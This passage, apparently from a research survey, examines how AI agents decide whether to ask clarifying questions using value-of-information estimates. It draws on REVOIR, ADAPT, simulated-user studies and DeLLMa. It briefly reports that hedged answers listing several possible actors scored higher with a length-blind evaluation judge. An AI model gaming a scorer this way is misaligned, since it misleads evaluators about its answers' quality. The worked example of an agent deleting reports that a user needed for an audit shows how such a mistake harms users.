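A request often leaves several preferences unstated. Someone who asks for breakfast may care about the milk, eggs, seasoning, drinks and order of serving. An agent can treat each interpretation as a complete set of preferences, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call a joint belief. In a factored belief, it instead keeps a separate probability for each preference.

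They compared the two on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent prepares breakfasts in a simulated household for test users with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk". The joint version kept six preference profiles, while the factored version kept 16 individual preferences, each with its own probability of belonging to the user. Sixteen yes/no preferences have 65,536 possible combinations, so the factored version covers far more possible users with 16 probabilities.

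The table shows the percentage of the user's preferences that the finished breakfast satisfied. In each cell, the first figure is for "seen" users and the second for held-out users. In the runs with examples, the prompts contained the true profiles of the seen users.

| Belief | Updating | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six whole profiles | Batch rescoring | 35.7 / 36.4 | 49.8 / 48.0 |
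| Six whole profiles | Incremental | 35.0 / 33.0 | 49.5 / 50.2 |
| 16 separate preferences | Batch rescoring | 49.2 / 51.0 | 56.3 / 55.8 |
| 16 separate preferences | Incremental | 51.5 / 49.5 | 58.8 / 56.0 |

Without examples, tracking preferences separately rather than jointly raised satisfaction from about 33–36% to 49–52%. Both versions asked roughly two questions per task, so the gain did not come from asking more. With examples, the advantage on held-out users shrank from about 16 percentage points to 7. The examples showed the model what a realistic set of preferences looks like, which helped the joint version more. Results for held-out users varied widely between test splits, with standard deviations of 7 to 9 points for the joint versions.

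Some of the factored version's advantage may come from its prompts. The prompt for individual preferences names categories to cover, including cooking method, side dishes, drinks and dietary restrictions, and describes the kitchen. The prompt for whole profiles does neither. A joint version with the same list of categories might have narrowed the gap.

Neither batch nor incremental updating was consistently better. Incremental updating did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four, never by more than 3.4 points. In the factored version, the comparison also changes the number of calls, because batch rescoring rates all the preferences in one call and incremental updating uses a separate call for each.

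A factored belief treats preferences as independent, so it misses how they group together. Suppose half of all users are vegan and avoid both milk and eggs, while the other half eat both. A factored belief assigns "avoids milk" and "avoids eggs" a probability of 0.5 each. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.25 to a user avoiding milk but eating eggs, and 0.25 to the reverse, although no such users exist.

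Assuming independence can distort the value of a question. Suppose a breakfast is worth 10 if it gets both preferences right and 0 otherwise. Under the true belief, acting now is worth 5. The answer to a question about milk also reveals the preference about eggs, so asking raises the value to 10, and the VOI is 5. Under independence, acting now seems worth 2.5 and acting after the answer 5, so the VOI is only 2.5. If the penalty for asking is 3, the agent skips a question it should ask.

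REVOIR can recover some of these links when it updates, because a language model does the scoring. If a user says "I'm vegan", the model can raise the probabilities of avoiding milk, eggs and honey together. But the belief itself still lacks the links, so when the factored agent plans a question, some of the combinations of preferences it draws to simulate users may be contradictory.

### How narrow the proposals are

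To show how overconfident a model's prior can be, Choudhury and colleagues sampled 200 independent guesses at a famous person after two rounds of 20 Questions. They prompted the model to brainstorm a diverse pool and avoid the most ubiquitous names, but the guesses still fell mostly on a few people, such as Vincent van Gogh.

In mode collapse, repeated samples from a model return to the same few familiar meanings, and rarer ones become hard to find. According to *PRISM* (2026), this affects models that have gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that the usual adjustments to random sampling often fail to recover meaningful diversity. An agent also gains less than it might expect from consulting a second model, because different models give substantially similar responses to open-ended prompts (*Forty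 Shades of Blue*, 2026).

The model may still be able to produce the missing possibilities. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The models often repeated themselves on common forms and topics, but large-scale sampling produced novel poems, and rare or unusual prompts brought the variety close to that of human writers. If the same is true of interpretations, a model could often produce the one the agent needs, but not in five attempts at an ordinary prompt.

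Asking a model for a list makes better use of each attempt than sampling independently, because the model can avoid repeating what it has already written. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how many of the valid answers to simple questions appeared in lists of different lengths. With GPT-4o, one answer covered 6% of the valid answers, ten covered 48%, 50 covered 90% and 1,000 covered 94%. Ten different valid answers could have covered at most 61%, so few of the first ten were repeated or invalid. Extending the list from 50 to 1,000 added only about four percentage points, which suggests that a possibility missing from a long list may stay missing however much longer the list becomes.

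Kobalczyk and colleagues measured the effect of telling GPT-3.5-turbo to produce a "diverse, and representative" set of animals. They took 330 different questions from earlier games and calculated how well, on average, each one divided the sampled animals. More varied samples should give higher scores.

| Animals sampled | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
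| 20 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Ten animals from the diversity prompt were almost as varied as 30 from the ordinary one. The benefit was much smaller with larger samples.

Another technique, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several responses and a probability for each, so one call supplies both the interpretations and the weights needed to build a belief. In the tests in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, it did no better overall than asking for all the answers. With GPT-4o, it covered 84% of valid answers at a length of 50, compared with 90% for the plain list. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that diversity increased further when researchers also restored some of the model's layers to their state before post-training. Prompting alone had therefore left correct answers unexpressed. Restoring layers requires access to the model's parameters, which users of most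 commercial models do not have.

### When the agent misses a rare interpretation

A narrow list of interpretations does the most damage when it omits one that is rare but harmful to get wrong. Suppose 98% of users who ask an agent to clear out old reports want them deleted, and 2% need them for an audit. Deleting the reports is worth 10 in the ordinary case and −400 in the audit case. Archiving them is worth 6 in both.

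| Action | Ordinary case (0.98) | Audit case (0.02) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −400 | 1.8 |
| Archive | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

With these probabilities, the agent should archive if it has to act now. If it could find out whether there is an audit, it would delete when there isn't one and archive when there is, for an average of $0.98\times10+0.02\times6=9.92$. The value of perfect information is therefore $9.92-6=3.92$. A question that reliably reveals whether there is an audit is well worth asking at a penalty of 1.

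Suppose the agent draws five independent interpretations from exactly the right distribution. The probability that none of them includes the audit is $0.98^5\approx0.90$. Deletion is then the best action under every interpretation the agent has drawn, so it computes a VOI of 0 for any question and deletes the reports. It expects a value of 10, but the true expected value of deleting is 1.8, which is 4.2 less than that of archiving. The agent would need 149 draws to have a 95% chance of including the audit at least once.

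Small samples seem to work much better for other measures. In one game of 20 Questions, Choudhury and colleagues found that ranking five questions by information gain gave the same order with ten candidates as with 85. Information gain depends on how evenly a question divides the candidates, which is largely determined by the common possibilities. In the audit example, however, the whole value of the question comes from a 2% possibility.

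More draws help only if the model produces the rare interpretation with roughly the right frequency. If mode collapse reduces its share from 2% to 0.2%, the agent needs about 1,500 draws instead of 149. REVOIR's question-answering version takes one list of five interpretations, ranked by plausibility, instead of drawing them at random. It always uses the model's most probable next token, so if the audit is the sixth most plausible interpretation, running the same prompt again will not add it to the list.

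Asking for distinct interpretations makes the audit more likely to appear, but the agent can then no longer estimate an interpretation's weight by counting how often it appears. An interpretation with a probability of 2% makes up about 2% of a large set of independent draws, whereas a list of distinct interpretations includes each one once, whether its probability is 90% or 0.1%. The agent therefore needs another way to set the weights. Choudhury and colleagues mention that one could in principle reweight the candidates by importance sampling, which corrects for how often the model would generate each one, but they chose not to rely on the model's own probabilities.

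In this example, the audit's exact weight hardly matters once the audit is on the list. If it is one of five equally weighted interpretations and the other four favour deletion, its weight is 20%, which is ten times too high. The computed VOI is then 3.2 instead of 3.92, but the agent still asks. Any weight between about 0.25% and 75% leads to the right decision when the penalty is 1.

Equal weights would mislead the agent if the risk were smaller. If only one user in 1,000 needed the reports for an audit, the true VOI would be 0.41, and the agent should delete them without asking. Five equally weighted interpretations would still give a VOI of 3.2. An agent that treats remote possibilities as equally likely will interrupt its users too often. Asking the model for probabilities could prevent this, but the model would have to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 50 chance.

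An agent could also look for dangerous omissions directly by prompting the model for circumstances in which the agent's preferred action would do serious harm. The three methods that generate their own interpretations or solutions instead use prompts meant to produce plausible or varied candidates, without mentioning what the agent is about to do.

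## Proposing questions and simulating the answers

Once the agent has a weighted list of interpretations, it needs candidate questions and a prediction of how the user would answer each one. In current systems, a language model supplies both. The agent tends to underestimate the value of asking if the model never writes the best question, and to overestimate it if the simulated user always gives a clear and correct answer.

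### Learning from questions that people asked

Researchers applied the value of information to clarifying questions before language models could write good ones. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) used data from StackExchange, a network of forums where people post technical problems and others often ask for missing details before they help. In the paper's example, someone needs help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu. It is sensible to ask which version of Ubuntu they have. Asking about the make of their wifi card is unlikely to help, and asking whether they run one exact version is too narrow, since a "no" would reveal very little.

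Their program scores a question by the usefulness of its likely answers:

$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q_i\mid x)=\sum_j p(y_j\mid x,q_i)\,U(x+y_j).$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_j$ is a possible answer, and $U(x+y_j)$ is a score for the post with that answer added. EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information, but the formula gives the expected value after an ordinary answer and does not subtract the post's current value. Leaving out that value doesn't change the ranking of questions, since it is the same for all of them, but the program needs it to decide whether to ask a question at all.

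The program uses a search engine to retrieve the ten most similar posts in the dataset. The questions asked about those posts become the candidate questions, and the posters' replies become the possible answers. A neural network then predicts roughly what an answer to each candidate question should look like. A possible answer gets more weight if it is close to this prediction and if the question it originally answered resembles the candidate. These weights need not add up to 1, so a question that resembles many of the others can score highly partly because it gets more total weight.

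A second network supplies the utility. Rao and Daumé extracted 77,097 triples of post, question and answer from three forums. They trained the network to give a score near 1 to the question and answer that belonged to a post, and near 0 to nine pairs taken from similar posts. The utility therefore reflects what people tend to ask, which is not quite the same as what would help solve the problem. The training labels were also noisy, because many of the nine other questions would have been good to ask.

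For the test, ten experts in Unix administration judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, two to a post. Each expert picked one best question and marked any others they considered valid. The two experts rarely agreed on the best question, so the table shows how often at least one of them picked a method's top-ranked question as best, and how often both considered it valid.

| Ranking method | Best for at least one expert | Valid for both experts | Question originally asked |
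|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.5% | 26.4% | 10.0% |
| Neural network, post and question | 21.9% | 31.6% | 15.4% |
| Neural network, post, question and answer | 25.2% | 34.4% | 20.5% |
| EVPI | 27.7% | 36.1% | 21.4% |

The networks with access to answers did better than the one without, and the EVPI method did best. However, the search always returned the post itself as the closest match, so the ten candidates included the question someone had actually asked about it, along with the answer. An assistant helping someone with a new post would not have that question on its list. When Rao and Daumé removed it, the neural methods still beat the simpler ones, but the differences among the neural methods were no longer statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the formula, or even access to answers, improved the choice under these more realistic conditions.

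Language models have since replaced all three parts. They write questions for the specific request instead of borrowing them from similar posts, and they simulate the user's answers instead of matching old ones. They also score the value of actions under each interpretation, rather than the utility of a completed post. This removes the need to collect thousands of training examples, but the answers in the calculation no longer come from real people.

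### Writing questions with a language model

In free generation, the model gets only the conversation and writes questions that might be useful. In conditional generation, it also gets the sampled interpretations and is prompted to write questions that split them into roughly equal groups. For the request to clear out the old reports, free generation might produce "How old is old?" or "Which folder are they in?" Conditional generation is more likely to produce "Do you need any of them kept?", which separates deleting everything from the other two interpretations.

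Choudhury and colleagues used both methods. In 20 Questions, their agent wrote 15 candidate questions per turn, using conditional generation whenever it had enough hypotheses. They found conditional generation effective when the hypotheses were distinct things, such as animals. It worked less well for learning a user's taste in films, where each hypothesis was a paragraph describing the user and the paragraphs overlapped. With as few as five of these profiles, almost any question could split the sample, including questions about accidental details of the wording. For films they therefore used free generation, with eight candidates per turn.

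REVOIR shows the model its interpretations and their weights. The model first writes one sentence about what information is still missing, then lists five distinct questions. The agent estimates the value of each question, subtracts the cost and keeps the one with the highest result. This is best-of-$K$ selection with $K=5$. Because the estimates contain errors, the estimated value of the selected question tends to be too high.

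Calculating the information gain of each candidate question can work much better than letting the model choose by its own judgment. In one of Choudhury and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4o identified 93% of the animals when the program calculated the information gain, and 70% when the model saw the same kind of candidate list and picked the question it judged most informative. It identified 45% when it wrote a single question directly, without a list of hypotheses or candidates.

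The agent can choose only from the questions that the model proposes. Suppose the only relevant question it proposes about the old reports is "Should I delete just the duplicates?" A "yes" has a probability of 0.1 and leads to an action worth 10. After a "no", the agent still archives, which is then worth about 7.8. The expected value with the answer is 8.0, so the VOI is 0.6. With a penalty of 1 for asking, the agent archives without asking, although the question about keeping reports would have been worth 2.0.

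A longer list reduces this risk only if its questions differ, and each additional question needs its own set of simulated answers. If each question had an independent 10% chance of being good, a list of five would include at least one good question 41% of the time, and a list of 15 would include one 79% of the time. But questions from the same prompt are not independent, and a model that misidentifies what matters may generate 15 versions of the same poor question.

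The instruction to split the interpretations evenly can steer the model away from valuable questions. In the earlier example, the question about an audit was valuable even though it divides the users 98 to 2. A model following the instruction would more likely propose a question about a harmless difference among the 98%. Telling the model which action the agent is about to take could counter this tendency.

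### Questions that can bring up something new

Questions written to distinguish between the sampled interpretations leave out any interpretation the sample missed. For example, if the user wants the reports moved to a colleague's folder, the model might offer only to delete them all, archive them or delete duplicates. The user may pick the closest option, and the agent will take the answer as confirmation of that interpretation.

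An open question, such as "What are these reports for?", gives the user a chance to mention the colleague. But the calculation doesn't include this benefit, because none of the simulated users will mention the colleague. Suppose that one user in ten has the missing interpretation and wants the reports moved, that archiving is worth nothing to these users, and that the other three interpretations keep their relative probabilities. The agent can ask the multiple-choice question at a penalty of 1, or an open question at a penalty of 1.5, because it takes longer to answer. Assume that the open question reveals what the user wants, and that a user with the missing interpretation answers "archive" to the multiple-choice question.

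| | Agent's estimate of VOI | Agent's estimate of net VOI | Actual VOI | Actual net VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.34 | 1.34 |
| Open question | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.34 | 1.84 |

The agent chooses the multiple-choice question because it takes less effort to answer and seems equally informative. The open question is better, since it also helps users whose interpretation is missing from the agent's sample.

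Open questions only partly help, because the agent must be able to add to its list after the reply, as REVOIR can, and the user must volunteer the right detail. A user who answers "they're just old sales reports" has replied truthfully without mentioning the colleague.

A "none of the above" option is a safeguard that is easier to add. Choudhury and colleagues included one in every multiple-choice question about films so that the simulated user did not have to pick an unsuitable answer.

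A designer could also reserve some probability for "something else" when valuing questions, so that open questions get credit for what they might reveal. In the example, the designer would need to estimate how often the list is incomplete and how badly the current best action would turn out in those cases. Past conversations might supply the first estimate, but the second depends on interpretations the agent has not yet generated.

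### Simulating the answers

To simulate an answer, the agent samples an interpretation from its belief and prompts the internal user model to reply as a user who holds that interpretation. It then updates the belief and finds the best action, as described earlier. The agent repeats this process and averages the results.

The revised belief has to cover all the interpretations. If the agent used only the one it drew, it would be assuming that every answer reveals exactly what the user means, so every question would seem to give perfect information.

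REVOIR shortens the procedure by simulating one free-text answer per question for each of its five interpretations. With five candidate questions, the agent has to simulate 25 answers each time it considers asking. After each answer, it has to revise its belief and write and score a new response to the user's request.

A simulated free-text answer can convey more than a real user would say, which inflates the estimated VOI. The prompt for REVOIR's internal user model describes a "brilliant laconic user" who puts as much relevant information as possible into one short sentence. Asked whether any old reports should be kept, such a user might say "Yes, archive them all" under one interpretation and "Yes, one copy of each" under another. The agent could then tell all three interpretations apart and would estimate the VOI at 2.6. If a real user would just say "yes", two interpretations would remain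 possible, and the question would be worth only 2.0.

The same prompt also makes answering seem like little effort for the user. REVOIR calculates the cost of an answer from its length, and in the main experiments the user's first 50 words add nothing to it. A one-sentence answer will almost always fall within that limit. A real user may need three messages to explain the situation, and the simulation leaves out that extra effort.

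Simulating one answer per interpretation also leaves out uncertainty about what the user would say. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that users give the wrong answer about keeping reports one time in ten. The most likely answer is still "no" from someone who wants everything deleted and "yes" from everyone else. An agent that simulates only these answers calculates a VOI of 2.0, when the true value is 0.36. Repeating REVOIR's simulation would not reveal the problem, because its output is not random.

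With the closed questions of Dong and colleagues, the model can instead predict how likely each answer is under each interpretation. The overall probability of an answer is then

$$p(y\mid q,b)\approx\sum_\theta p(y\mid q,\theta)\,b(\theta).$$

With the error rate above, "no" has a probability of $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$.

These probabilities correct the VOI only if the agent also uses them to revise its belief. In Dong and colleagues' method, the model makes a new estimate of the belief after each simulated answer. If it assumes the "no" is correct, deleting everything still seems to be worth 10, and the computed VOI remains 2.0.

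Closed answers also leave out anything that does not fit the options. A user might really reply "Yes, the tax ones, until June", and the agent would learn which reports matter, why, and for how long. An agent that predicts only "yes" and "no" cannot include the value of these details in its estimate, so it may underestimate how much a conversation would help. The user also loses an easy way to correct a false assumption in the question.

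Choudhury and colleagues likewise use closed answers, and calculate answer probabilities directly from the model's output scores where these are available. This avoids the random error of estimating the probabilities from a few sampled answers. They advise against assuming that an interpretation determines the answer. In one of their examples, an agent trying to identify a famous person could ask whether that person prefers thrash metal to death metal. Hearing the answer would hardly narrow the search, because it is almost as hard to predict for someone who knows who the person is as for someone who doesn't. The question may still seem informative, because its answer is hard to predict.

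They tested this point by removing the part of the calculation that accounts for answers being uncertain even when the hypothesis is known. The success rate in 20 Questions fell by 5 to 25 percentage points in all 18 combinations of model and topic. For GPT-4o on the celebrities topic, it fell from 86% to 64%. The test concerns information gain, but questions with uncertain answers can also mislead an agent that estimates VOI by treating each simulated answer as certain.

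Another choice is whether the internal user model should see the earlier conversation. REVOIR includes it in the prompt, whereas Choudhury and colleagues normally show the model only the hypothesis and the new question. They argue that the hypothesis already contains what the model needs and that extra text may distract it. Adding the conversation lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons, by up to 14 points, and raised it slightly in the other two. The answers in these games were facts, but a real user's reply can depend on the earlier conversation, for instance when the user is tired of questions or thinks an earlier answer already covered the point.

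### When the user is not sure

A simulated user who is given a fully stated interpretation can answer almost any relevant question about it. Real users may not have decided what they want, may not understand the question, or may not want to spend time answering. An agent that ignores these possibilities will overestimate the value of asking.

Suppose 30% of replies about the old reports are "not sure", and users are equally likely to say this whatever they meant. After such a reply, the agent's belief doesn't change, so it archives the reports, which is worth 7.4. The other 70% of the time it gets a clear answer, worth 9.4 on average. The expected value is $0.7\times9.4+0.3\times7.4=8.8$, so the VOI is 1.4 instead of 2.0. With a penalty of 1.5 for asking, the agent should archive without asking, but an agent that always expects a clear answer would ask.

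More generally, if a fraction $r$ of replies carry no information, the VOI is $(1-r)$ times what it would be with clear answers. This can change which question is best. A multiple-choice question that would be worth 2.6 with clear answers is worth only 1.3 if half the users cannot answer it. A simpler question that would be worth 2.0 with clear answers is worth 1.8 if nine out of ten users can answer it, so it is the better choice.

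Sometimes "not sure" does carry information. Suppose users who want everything deleted always answer "no", while 60% of the others answer "not sure". The overall rate of "not sure" is still 30%, but the reply now rules out "delete all". The agent therefore responds to it just as it does to "yes", and the question keeps its full value of 2.0. A designer needs to know which users give vague replies as well as how often.

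In this example, wrong answers reduce the VOI much more than vague ones. The VOI falls to 0.36 when 10% of answers are wrong, but is still 1.4 when 30% are uninformative. The agent can fall back on archiving after a vague reply, whereas a confident wrong answer can lead it to delete reports that the user needs.

### Tests of simulated users

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with an internal user model that was too optimistic. In the question-answering experiments, a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the test user. For this test, it gave a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess," on 20% of clarification turns. The internal user model's prompt did not account for these replies, so the agent kept planning as if the user were attentive.

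REVOIR had the highest correctness score of the methods tested when its answer ended the conversation, with both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. When users could correct the answer, REVOIR with the smaller model scored within 0.004 of a version that chose questions by information gain, while asking about half as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues then raised the rate of dismissive replies from 30% to 90% in steps, using the smaller model. Correctness stayed fairly steady for the two versions that tracked a belief over interpretations, but visibly declined for agents that decided what to do through written reasoning alone.

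This is a fairly gentle test of a wrong user model. A dismissive reply is easy to recognize and does not point the agent toward the wrong interpretation. The agent could also ask up to ten questions per conversation. Even if 90% of replies are dismissive, ten questions have a 65% chance of getting at least one real answer. The correctness score does not count the user's wasted time, which is the main harm from asking people who cannot or will not answer. The smaller model also scored 0.49 without clarification and 0.54 with REVOIR and an attentive user, so even useless replies could not lower its score much.

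The test user also resembles the internal user model more than a person might. The two use different prompts and usually different language models, but both are told to answer in one sentence from a written description of what the user meant, and both use the same fixed phrase when a question does not apply. Choudhury and colleagues similarly used different language models to ask and answer questions. Their method kept its advantage, which in the film task was clearest when the two models came from different families. This makes it less likely that the method works only when a model predicts itself, but the answers still came from a language model.

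Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared their test user with people. Readers recruited from a university saw what the user had meant and a record of the conversation, then judged whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. The analysis covered 89 conversations.

| | Simulated user satisfied | Simulated user not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdict: satisfied | 64 | 10 |
| Human verdict: not satisfied | 7 | 8 |

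The simulated user and people agreed in 72 of the 89 cases, or 81%. But people were satisfied in 74 cases, so accepting every answer would have matched their verdicts slightly more often. People agreed with 64 of the simulated user's 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. Some of the disagreement may be due to people being lenient, since six of the answers that only the simulated user rejected conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

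If a test user rejects too many answers, acting first and waiting for a correction seems less useful. The study provides no direct evidence about replies to clarifying questions, because the readers judged only the final answers. To check the part of the simulation that determines VOI, researchers would need to give people the same interpretations and questions and compare their replies with the simulated ones.

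Larger comparisons show systematic differences between simulated and real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. Each person received written instructions about what the customer wanted and talked to the same AI agent. The researchers compared these conversations with those of 31 simulators.

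The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly adjusted to the agent's mistakes where a person might have objected. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human behaviour and feedback, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

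Simulated customers who supply every detail at the start leave less to clarify, so testing an agent with them may make questions seem unnecessary. The same clarity in the agent's internal user model makes the agent overestimate how useful each answer will be. The index compares overall rates of behaviour, such as how often users express uncertainty, so a simulator with a high score could still give the wrong answer to a particular question. The human participants were also playing a role from written instructions, and real customers may be less clear about what they want.

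A more capable language model is not necessarily a better simulated user. Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between general ability and realism in most model families. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by training assistants with different simulated users and then testing the assistants with 283 people. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

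Practising with the role-playing model made no detectable difference to the assistant, which people preferred to the original 51% of the time. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the simulator trained on real messages 58% of the time. In automated tests, adding real opening messages and descriptions of different personalities made the role-playing simulator more useful, but still less useful than the one trained on real messages. Enlarging the simulator trained on real messages improved it, but enlarging the role-playing model brought no clear gain.

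The two studies' results differ on whether training on real messages is enough. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8B, a model trained in much the same way, scored 62.0, below most of the prompted general-purpose models in the main results. It was smaller than the model Suh and colleagues used, and it had to play customers with detailed goals instead of continuing ordinary chatbot conversations. A simulator may need training examples from the setting where the agent will use it.

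*SimBench* (2025) tested how well 45 language models predict the responses of groups of people, using 20 datasets. Larger models did better, but even the best had limited ability. It also found a trade-off between the usual training that makes models helpful and their ability to reproduce diverse opinions. That trade-off matters for the closed-answer method, which needs the whole range of likely answers, not just the most common one. However, *SimBench* used standardized questions rather than conversations, and its groups did not share a known interpretation of a request.

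A designer could use records of real conversations to estimate how often users answer clearly, misunderstand or give up, and build those rates into the simulation, provided the records include the failures. Rao and Daumé used real answers, but they selected posts that the author had later updated. Someone who saw a clarifying question and never came back would not appear in their data, so a model trained on it would also expect people to answer too often.

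## Estimating how well an action would turn out

For a real request, someone has to choose a utility for each action under each interpretation, or a language model has to estimate it. The agent must also be able to compare these utilities with the downside of asking.

### Rewards that the experimenter sets

The simplest solution is to fix the utilities in advance. In the guessing tasks of Dong and colleagues, a correct animal is worth 1, a correct diagnosis is worth 10, and a wrong answer is worth 0. With a reward of $R$ for a correct answer, the VOI of a question is $R$ times the amount it raises the probability of answering correctly. If asking a question reduces utility by 0.05, it is worth asking only if it raises that probability by more than 5 percentage points for an animal, or 0.5 percentage points for a diagnosis.

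In one example, the model was 90% confident in an incorrect diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped there. The VOI agent valued its next step at 0.70, well above the cost, and kept asking until it reached the correct diagnosis, constipation.

Fixed rewards contain no scoring error, but they reflect only the differences the experimenter thought of. Every wrong diagnosis gets a reward of 0, so missing appendicitis counts as no worse than confusing two mild complaints. Fixed rewards also require a list of correct answers, which doesn't exist for a request to write an email or reorganize a folder.

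### Scoring an answer against each interpretation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model score the agent's proposed answer. For each interpretation, the prompt asks whether the answer addresses what the user wanted, omits anything important, or includes irrelevant material. A 10 means that it fully and correctly does what the user wanted, a 5 that it does so partially, and a 0 that it misses the point. The program divides the score by 10 and averages over the weighted interpretations:

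$$\hat V(a)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\,\hat U(\theta_n,a).$$

If the model proposes $K$ actions, the agent picks the one with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for making the user read it. The agent also uses this best-of-$K$ method to select questions. With five questions, five simulated replies to each and five interpretations, the agent needs about 130 scores for each decision, even if it considers only one answer at a time.

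REVOIR considers only one answer at a time in the question-answering experiments, to save computation. The model writes a single answer based on the weighted interpretations, and REVOIR uses that answer's value to approximate the value of the best action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derive a bound on how much utility this can lose. Suppose utilities range from −20 to 10, and each proposal independently has a 50% chance of being the best action. With one proposal, the expected loss could be as high as 15. With five, it is less than 1, because the agent loses utility only if none of the five is the best action. The bound assumes that the agent can recognize the best proposal, so it leaves out scoring errors. Choosing the proposal with the highest score tends to amplify those errors.

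The scorer has no reference answer, so it can check facts only against what the model has learned. If the model has learned incorrectly that an actor appeared in a film, it may include that in its answer and then give the answer a 10. In REVOIR, the same language model also proposes the interpretations and simulates the user's replies, so an error like this can affect every part of the calculation without producing visible disagreement.

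This can make questions look too valuable. Suppose two interpretations are equally likely, and a successful result under the right one is worth 10. An agent that expects to succeed once it knows what the user means will value a perfect answer at $10-5=5$. If it actually succeeds only 60% of the time, the answer is worth $6-3=3$. With a penalty of 4 for asking, the agent would ask even though the penalty exceeds the answer's value. Its main problem is a lack of knowledge or skill, which the user's answer won't fix.

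The scoring rules can also reward hedging. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from four versions of the film. The experiment's evaluation judge, a separate model that scores the final answers, did not penalize length, and such answers scored higher than those from agents that asked questions. If the agent's own scorer also ignores length, an answer that covers every interpretation gets a high score under each one, and clarification appears worthless. That may be right when the answer is a short list of actors, but an agent can't cover every interpretation when they require incompatible actions, such as deleting the reports and keeping them.

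Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the evaluation judge's preferences with those of human readers. Each comparison used two final answers to the same question, one from REVOIR and one from another agent. The readers considered the two equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, the judge favoured the same answer as the readers 41 times (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%).

This result gives little evidence about the scorer that REVOIR uses when deciding whether to ask. The evaluation judge is a different language model and sees the correct answer, so it can check for contradictions. The planning scorer doesn't see the correct answer and can't make this check. Its task is also harder because it must estimate how much better one answer is than another, which the VOI depends on, while the readers indicated only which answer they preferred.

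### Planning, simulating and judging

An agent that prepares breakfast can't score its result before it has cooked anything. In the ADAPT household tasks, REVOIR therefore estimates the result in three steps:

1. A planner writes a numbered list of physical actions, based on the current belief about the user's preferences.
2. A simulator predicts the final state of the kitchen, including what the plan mixed or cooked, where everything ended up and the order of serving.
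3. A judge marks each possible preference as satisfied, violated or irrelevant.

The score is the number of satisfied preferences divided by the number satisfied or violated. When the agent keeps a separate probability $p_m$ for each preference, it uses these probabilities as weights:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_m p_m\,\mathbf 1[\text{preference }m\text{ satisfied}]}{\sum_m p_m\,\mathbf 1[\text{preference }m\text{ satisfied or violated}]}.$$

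This formula only approximates the expected score. Suppose the plan uses non-dairy milk and serves drinks last. The user wants non-dairy milk with probability 0.9 and wants drinks first with probability 0.3, so the formula gives $0.9/(0.9+0.3)=0.75$. If the two preferences are independent, the average score among users who hold at least one of them is 0.82.

The three steps make it easier to find a mistake, since a designer can read the plan and the predicted kitchen. But an error in one step carries over to the next. If the simulator wrongly assumes the kitchen has oat milk, the judge will mark the preference for non-dairy milk as satisfied. The agent also doesn't follow the plan it scored. Once it stops asking questions, it chooses each action separately as the kitchen changes, so the breakfast it makes may differ from the one it planned.

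Llama-3.1-70B does all three jobs, and it also proposes and scores the preferences, writes the questions and simulates the test user. The final results are more trustworthy than the agent's estimates, because a program checks the actual state of the kitchen against the user's preferences. But the program weights all preferences equally, so giving dairy milk to someone who avoids it lowers the score no more than serving the coffee too late.

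### Utilities from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to put a number on each. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models, to help with decisions such as which fruit a farmer should plant. The unknown states are facts about the world, such as the weather and demand, and the system never asks the user a question. It still fills in the same kind of table, with a utility for every action in every state.

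The model first lists factors that could affect the result and a few possible values for each. It describes the chance of each value in words such as "likely", and the program converts these words to numbers. The program then draws possible states, combines them with the available actions, and has the model rank the combinations in batches of 32. Consecutive batches share some combinations, which links their rankings.

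The program converts the rankings into pairwise preferences and fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which each combination $i$ has a utility $u_i$ and

$$P(i\text{ preferred to }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

It averages the fitted utilities of each action over the sampled states and recommends the action with the highest average.

With GPT-4, the best version picked the most profitable crop in 73% of 120 problems and the best stock in 64% of another 120. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 33% and 35% with a simple prompt. The models' preferences matched those of Liu and colleagues 65% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, while the human annotators agreed with one another 77.5% of the time. For the stocks, using only the top choice in each batch worked better than using the full ranking, perhaps because the model's ordering of the other options was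 mostly noise.

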